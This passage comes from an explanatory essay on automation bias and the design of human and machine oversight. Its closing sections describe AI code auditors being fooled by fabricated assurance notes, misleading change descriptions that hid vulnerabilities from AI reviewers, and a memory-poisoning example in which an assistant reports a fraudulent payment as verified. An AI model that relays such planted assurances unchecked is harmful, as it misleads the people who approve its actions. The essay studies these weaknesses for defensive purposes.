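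Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found it in people supervising semi-automated trains, running industrial processes and watching for intruders on computer networks. A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that time spent watching is only part of the explanation. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

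After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied in reliability. Tiredness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been watching for the same time. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and varying the system's reliability made no difference.

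These results suggest that people with other work to do pay less attention to a machine whose behaviour doesn't change. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency in general. An attacker therefore benefits from leaving the system's ordinary behaviour alone. The good results with a single task are only partly reassuring, since recruiters and clerks usually have other things to do. Lyell and Coiera's review also found automation bias in single tasks when advice was complicated to verify, whereas a gauge is easy to read.

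People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even without automation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare isn't always a mistake. Take a searcher with a *d′* of 2 (the measure of ability used earlier to assess HAT-Lab's warnings), for whom a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. When half the images contain a target, the policy with the fewest errors misses 16% of the targets. When 1% do, it misses 90%, because accepting weaker evidence would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. The searcher should keep the miss rate at 16% only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a bomb in a suitcase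 is easily that much worse than a false alarm, and missing a tampered payment may be too.

Some of the misses may come more from pressing the usual button out of habit than from failing to see the target. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. The searchers had apparently noticed many of the rare targets just after pressing the button. Wolfe's group later used images more like real luggage and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers, so habitual responses explain only part of the problem.

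### Approving by habit

AI coding agents give people many chances to approve actions out of habit. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%.

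A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.9%. To find out whether people are reading the requests, researchers have to include some that nobody should approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine request on screen. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

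The decline within a session accounts for few of the missed commands. If testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, about 179 would have caught the dangerous command instead of 143, a difference of 36 of the 910 who missed it. Most testers either weren't reading carefully from the beginning or saw no reason to object. Those who weren't reading carefully may have brought the habit from other software.

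The decline may not be an effect of repetition. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the people who saw the command after 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways that random timing would largely rule out, such as working faster or having tasks that produced more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% also doesn't prove that testers became worse at recognising danger, for the same reason that HAT-Lab's results were ambiguous. If testers blocked 3% of safe commands early in a session and 0.5% later, their *d′* would be 0.93 both times. If they kept blocking 3%, their *d′* would fall from 0.93 to 0.24. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands, so either is possible.

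The testers were not working on their own projects, and a command that would wipe out months of someone's work might have seemed harmless in a test environment. People would probably be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The low rate is still hard to dismiss, because the test only involved counting who approved an obviously dangerous command, but it is weaker evidence of what experienced developers do with their own code.

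In ordinary use, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than a line of shell code. The 39% shows that the same users can say no when a question seems to call for a decision. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so we can't conclude that they would notice a dangerous one.

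Many users go further and turn the requests off. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. This is a deliberate choice, whatever habits led to it, and it can make sense for someone who rarely reads the requests. Suppose one command in a thousand would do $1,000 of damage. A person who catches 13.6% of such commands saves an average of 14 cents per request. But if each request takes ten seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, it costs about 28 cents. A developer who caught every dangerous command would save a dollar per request, so the interruptions would be worthwhile.

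### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

After seeing a system fail, some people stop using it instead of checking it more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. They chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay, at a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither.

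The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, with 2,367 participants in total. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human. When the model and a person made the same mistake, participants lost confidence in the model faster. The researchers compare this with drivers who forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but stop trusting a satnav that does the same.

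The rule for learning from a good record suggests a milder response to one failure. After 98 successes, a single failure raises the estimated chance of another from 1% to 2/101, or about 2%. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were in a somewhat different position, since they saw a string of imperfect forecasts and may have expected near-perfection. But many of those who saw both forecasters' results still chose the worse forecaster, despite having the evidence they needed to choose correctly.

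People also had to use either the model or the human for all their paid predictions, so the experiments measured whether they abandoned the model but couldn't show whether they would have checked it more closely. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A little control may therefore be enough to keep people using a system they have seen fail. The power to refuse an agent's requests might reassure people in the same way, even if they rarely use it.

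### Following a robot that has just got lost

A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, seems to show the opposite. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes.

*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the study, which was published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. About 300 students toured virtual buildings with a robot guide that took two wrong turns and admitted them. Then either a fire began, and they smelled smoke and felt heat, or a shooting began, and they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it. Overall, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the danger. The figure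 was 69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a less human-looking one. When the robot switched itself off instead, everyone escaped or hid.

The participants clearly knew how to reach safety without the robot, but they could still have followed it because they thought the simulation required them to. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a very similar set-up that was meant to rule this out. In that version, the robot told participants that they could go anywhere and use any visible exit, and gave them two minutes to explore. This weakens the objection, but people who have agreed to follow a guide in an experiment may still feel that they ought to.

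The results conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the model's mistakes with people who hadn't, but in the 2023 design every robot that led people in the emergency had already got lost. If the new study worked the same way, it shows that many people will follow a robot despite its mistakes. It doesn't show that the mistakes made no difference, since perhaps 80% would have followed a robot with a perfect record.

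An earlier experiment did vary the robot's record. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot led volunteers to a conference room, sometimes going into the wrong room and circling first. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards a back exit instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had just seen it perform badly. That half was only 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even if 20% of such people would refuse to follow, a group of 13 would include no refusals about one time in 18.

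The emergency probably explains part of why these results differ from Dietvorst and colleagues'. The Georgia Tech researchers noted that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. They suggested that people under time pressure come to see the robot as an authority figure. According to 홍, the UC Merced researchers similarly think that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them look for someone to depend on. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare the forecasters calmly and had nobody to follow.

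It may also matter whether the failure seems relevant to the decision. The business-school model made its mistakes on the same kind of prediction that people were about to bet on. A robot that takes a wrong turn on a tour might still have a fire map or a link to the alarm system, so following it in a fire isn't obviously foolish. In the Georgia Tech experiments, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also fit this pattern, since they caught more hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task.

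Another possible explanation is how responsible people feel for the decision. Colin Holbrook, whose laboratory developed the virtual-reality method, says in UC Merced's *How I AI* that people often treat these robots as social partners and may feel less responsible when the robot is "in charge". The business-school participants were choosing whose predictions would earn them money, which may have made the decision feel more like their own.

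A more expressive robot may lose more trust when it makes mistakes. In a Drexel University experiment published as *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), 50 men talked with either an animated or a motionless version of a humanoid robot that sometimes made mistakes. Drexel's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that participants treated the motionless robot's errors more like isolated glitches, and their trust in it depended less on how it behaved. This casts some doubt on the idea that the humanoid robot's rate was higher in the UC Merced experiment because people forgive a machine more readily when it seems human. Those participants might instead have trusted the humanoid more to begin with, or found it harder to walk away from. But expressiveness and a human shape are different things, and the two experiments can't settle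 which explanation is right.

An attacker can exploit either response. One who wants people to follow tampered advice can avoid visible failures on the decisions that matter, because failures on other decisions may do little to make people check. An attacker could also make a good fraud detector fail conspicuously a few times so that staff stop using it. If the staff react as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, they will go back to their own less accurate judgement.

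## Which defences reduce these errors?

A defence has to help people tell good advice from bad, because staff who abandon a good fraud detector after a few staged failures are no safer than staff who obey a corrupted one. Warnings help only a little. Some evidence supports making people decide before they see the advice, holding them accountable for accuracy, and planting errors for them to find, but most of it comes from experiments where the advice was wrong but not deliberately corrupted. The most direct test of fabricated evidence used language models rather than people as the checkers, and they often accepted a false all-clear unless a separate step made them test it.

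### Warnings, and errors that outlast the aid

A warning is meant to weaken people's expectation that the machine is right. HAT-Lab's interrupting alert got more people to report something odd, but that study had no untampered agent for comparison. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) measured people's decisions rather than their reports, and also what happened after the aid was removed.

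Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. For the first 60 samples, they saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which had a 60–40 split towards the same colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the aid. A selective attacker would build an aid that fails on only one kind of case, as this one did, but nobody in the experiments suspected an attack, and the warnings mentioned only error and bias.

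The first experiment had 175 students, and the other two had 198 and 243 people recruited online. The table gives the share of misleading samples that people got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two versions of the aid.

| Experiment and group | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% of the advice is right | 20% | 13% |
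| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: same warning as in 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, but never had the aid | 4% | 6% |

People who never had the aid found the task easy, so nearly all the errors in the third experiment came from the aid. The warning hardly reduced these errors while the aid was on. Once the aid was gone, people who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake four times as often as people who had never seen it.

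Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped to stop people acquiring the aid's bias, because in the last phase the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided group and the warned group did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. But the second experiment used the same warning and found a clearer benefit. Averaged over the two experiments, the warning cut errors by about 8 percentage points with the aid on and about 12 afterwards. The effect is probably real, but it leaves most of the harm in place.

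The wording of a warning may matter less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, stressing the error rate worked better than stressing the accuracy rate, but the difference between those two groups (13% and 20%) could easily be due to chance.

Most participants knew that the aid made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of unwarned users of the aid said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. But knowing the error rate didn't tell them which recommendations were wrong, so they still had to examine each sample.

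Some errors remained after the aid was removed, so repairing a system after an attack may not end its effects. A recruiter who has spent months with a doctored ranking may go on favouring the same sort of applicant once the software is fixed. The experiments don't show how long the errors last, because the unaided phase followed immediately, but they do suggest that the errors can spread to new kinds of cases. In the third experiment, former users of the aid were more likely than unaided people to classify evenly split samples, which they had not seen before, in the direction of its mistake. In the first two experiments, warnings made no detectable difference to the errors that remained after the aid was removed.

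Warned people did about as well as the others on the remaining samples, so the warnings seemed to do no harm there. However, anyone who could count cells by eye could ignore the aid without losing accuracy. A warning can do harm when people need the advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people became less likely to trust a fair model when a warning about bias came with it.

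### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. It targets anchoring and the loss of doubt, which both depend on the person seeing the machine's answer before forming their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had less. Some had to decide before seeing a simulated AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Two other groups got the suggestion straight away with a simple explanation, and one group had no AI.

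The forcing steps significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with the simple explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a serious problem for a product that people can stop using or set to approve everything. The steps also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The wrong suggestions were deliberate but not designed to be persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show how well the steps would work against a chatbot that argues for its answer.

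Deciding before seeing the advice probably gives only partial protection. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study and the medically trained participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment all answered first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Deciding first does reliably leave a record, such as the manager's own estimate for the repair, that an auditor can compare with the final decision.

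*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, also had people answer before seeing advice. Its 400 participants answered law-school logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers presented the advice in one of three ways meant to improve reliance, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain passages. These reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve people's use of advice overall, because people also made less use of good advice. Reduced overreliance is therefore not enough to show that a design improves decisions. Because all participants answered first, the experiment can't show what effect that step had.

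### Answering for the decision

People who skip checks often face few consequences when a decision goes wrong. Holding them accountable, by making them explain themselves, is meant to change that. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task much like the one in their 1999 experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer errors than those who were not.

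It therefore matters what people are held accountable for. If a company judges its payment clerk by how many drafts she clears in an hour, checking them makes her performance look worse because it slows her down.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 experiment, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no detectable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The failures in both experiments imitated malfunctions rather than deliberate tampering.

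Accountability can also make people rely more on automated advice. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow AI advice against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. For example, a clerk who approves a payment that the software has cleared can say she followed procedure, but if she holds up a genuine payment on a hunch, she has to defend the hunch. Accountability protects against overreliance only where the organisation also holds people responsible for approvals they didn't check.

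Paying people for correct answers acts on the same motive, and in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments it only slightly reversed the drop in "I don't know" answers caused by an AI assistant.

### Planting errors for people to find

People become less vigilant when there is almost nothing to find, so one remedy is to add fake targets. At airports, a system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage and alerts screeners when they miss one. This gives screeners practice and feedback that real bombs are too rare to provide, and lets their employer measure how many of the fake threats they catch.

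Laboratory evidence supports the idea. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues showed that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The searchers became more willing to say they saw a target, but no better at telling targets from clutter, so they also raised more false alarms. Those extra false alarms are worth accepting in a search for bombs, but less so when each one delays somebody's wages.

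Two older experiments apply similar training to automated advice. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 study with the spacecraft simulation, some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with pairs of students, training about automation bias itself reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Omission errors may be harder to train away because when the aid misses an event, there is no wrong instruction for a person to question.

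Planting errors is also the easiest way to measure how well a reviewer catches them. Suppose a clerk reviews 5,000 payment drafts a year and five are fraudulent. Even if the company eventually discovers all five and finds that she caught three, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 15% and 95%. If the company plants 100 false drafts and she catches 60, the plausible range narrows to between 50% and 70%. The planted drafts add 2% to her work. The company can estimate her false-alarm rate from her objections to ordinary drafts.

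A clerk may approve a planted payment, so the company needs a reliable way to stop it. People also learn to find the kind of error that the employer thought of planting, so a clerk who practises on altered account numbers may get no better at noticing a genuine invoice for goods that never arrived. None of these studies tested the training against an attacker who knew what it covered.

### Showing where information came from

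People are tempted by verification shortcuts because a proper check takes too long. A provenance display is meant to shorten the check by showing the source next to each piece of advice. For example, a payment draft might show that the amount came from the signed order and the bank details came from an email that arrived yesterday. A clerk who has only one minute to check the draft can then spend it on the bank details.

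Lumbroso describes two results that support the approach. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that showing people similar past examples improved their decisions, while listing the factors behind a prediction did not. Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

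Neither experiment used planted sources like those of Choi and colleagues, which are the obvious way to defeat such a display. To help against tampering, a display has to show who could have changed a source as well as what the source contains. An email from outside the company may carry the same account number as an entry in the company's own supplier file, but only the email could have come from anyone with an internet connection. A display also helps only if people look at it, and the students whom Ouyang and Narechania observed rarely did.

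Lumbroso proposes that agents record, for every consequential choice, what would have made them choose differently. An agent that merges two versions of a file might report that it kept the newer one. If it adds that the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a reviewer can open the older file and check. Lumbroso would judge a record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent would do if the situation changed. A compromised agent could still invent a reason, but unlike a bare "done", that reason gives reviewers a claim they can check and may find false. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own projects but has not run a trial, so we don't know how much time it takes or how many false reasons people would catch.

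### Can a second machine check the first?

A machine could replace a bored human reviewer because it doesn't tire after 50 approvals, but its usefulness depends on whether it tests the first machine's output or accepts it without checking. Liu and Gao designed their October 2026 study of AI code auditors to distinguish these two cases.

The study used pairs of functions (short units of a program) from real C and C++ software, one containing a security flaw and the other the corrected version. A good auditor should flag the flawed version and clear the corrected one. The analysis tool's notes on each function were either true, a false assurance that a missing safety check was present on a particular line, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. An auditor could detect either kind of false note by reading the function. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four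 companies and 16,572 audits.

In one comparison, a DeepSeek model caught 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect. With them, the model correctly cleared 79% of the corrected functions instead of 67%. It looked for the check that was reported missing and found it.

Some models flag almost everything, and an alarm can't push them any further. To allow for this, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards its own claim:

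asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)]

A model that followed both kinds of note equally would score zero. After fixing their hypothesis, the researchers tested seven new models. Their average score was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven scored above zero.

The models could usually have caught the lies. When the researchers asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In ordinary audits, it had disputed only 28% of the assurances, compared with 80% of the alarms. An assurance suggests that somebody has already checked, so it prompts less searching than an alarm does. This resembles Skitka's finding that people weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they have it but often don't look for it. The study had no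 human auditors, so it doesn't show whether models defer more or less than people would.

The researchers then tried to make the models more careful. The table gives the share of flawed functions that a model caught despite false assurances.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify, first set of code | 64% | 82% |
| The same, on new code | 38% | 45% |
| Check each claim separately and show the refuted ones, new code | 54% | 66% |
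| The same, with a model from Alibaba | 78% | 84% |

The first change looked best on the code used to select it, but its gain on new code could have been chance. Separate checking still helped the DeepSeek model on new code, without making true notes less useful. The gain for Alibaba's model could be chance, and that model also caught slightly fewer flaws when the notes were true. Separate checking doubles the number of model calls, and the DeepSeek model still missed a third of the flaws.

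Two further defences tested on a model resemble defences for people. The first, a provenance display, printed the source line beside each claim. It made no difference to how the model responded to false assurances, even though the printed line contradicted them. The second, a form of cognitive forcing, had the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes. This gave only about 5 points of protection but helped the model make better use of true notes.

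This study is a closer test of tampering than most experiments with people because its notes were fabricated, but the researchers wrote notes that anyone could refute and didn't adapt them to each model. Real attackers can write notes that are harder to refute and adapt them to the model they are targeting. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers in commercial use. Cruder versions raised suspicion and backfired. In another study that Liu and Gao cite, separating the code from comments that the model couldn't verify worked better than telling the model to distrust those comments.

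A second machine is therefore most useful when it checks against a source the attacker doesn't control and isn't given the first machine's conclusion. For the clerk's payments, this could be a program that compares the bank details with the company's supplier file and ignores the agent's claim to have already checked them.

### The price of distrust

Any of these defences can go too far. Suppose that advice is wrong with probability *p*, and that a defence lowers the rate at which people follow wrong advice by *w* and the rate at which they follow right advice by *r*. If following wrong advice costs *L* and rejecting right advice costs *G*, the defence pays for itself only when

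*p* × *w* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *G*

If advice is wrong 5% of the time, and following wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice, a defence that stops people from following a fifth of all wrong advice (*w* = 0.20) is worthwhile only if it makes them reject no more than about 1% of the right advice, even ignoring the time it takes. If following wrong advice does 50 times as much harm, the same defence is worthwhile until it makes people reject more than half of the right advice.

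A general warning encourages equal suspicion of every decision. It makes more sense to save intrusive steps for decisions that are high-stakes and hard to reverse, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. People might also still read the steps if they are rare. An attacker's best response is to stay below the threshold that triggers them, as in the manager's case, so some random checks below it are worthwhile.

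People who overrule a machine also bring their own biases. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score and could depart from it. Their departures differed by race, even among defendants with identical scores. Nobody could see this in a single case, because judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Researchers found the pattern only by analysing the sentences together. A defence that encourages people to override a system also needs a check on the overrides.

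### What the rules ask for

European law now names automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can do the job. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, to spot anomalies, and "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. They must also be able to override it. (Article 15 deals separately with cybersecurity, including attempts to alter a system's output.)

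None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

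Awareness alone does not prevent all of these errors. The warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that AI can be biased, and most had noticed the aid's errors, but they still got 32% of the misleading samples wrong. A supplier might try to satisfy this part of the article with a similar warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty on suppliers, while much of the bias comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A supplier can add a warning to résumé-ranking software, but the employer decides how long a recruiter has to review four hundred applications.

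Security guidance treats the same weakness as something attackers exploit. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025, and the ninth entry is human-agent trust exploitation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), summarises it: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions." Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks on the list are not theoretical, and they name a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten, but not for this one.

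*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an invented example in which an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then reports that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified," and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment. Liu and Gao's models often left this kind of false assurance unchecked. The presentation's general remedies include human approval for each action an agent takes, but the attack in the example defeats that step.

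Green (2022) made the broader case against relying on such approvals in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that requiring it makes matters worse, because it makes a faulty system seem legitimate and lets the agency and the vendor shift the blame to whoever gave the approval. Lumbroso similarly argues that someone can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval of an AI agent's work without understanding any of that work.

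Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's premise, but oversight need not be a formality, because its quality depends on its design, and designs can be tested. Green's own proposal would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan. For the payment clerk, that evidence would be the share of planted frauds she stops and the share of genuine payments she holds up, measured under her normal workload. The company could compare her results with those of a colleague who decides first, or of a program that checks the supplier file.

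In one such test, Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands planted among their requests. The company has since moved most approvals to an automated check, which needs the same kind of test, including false assurances.
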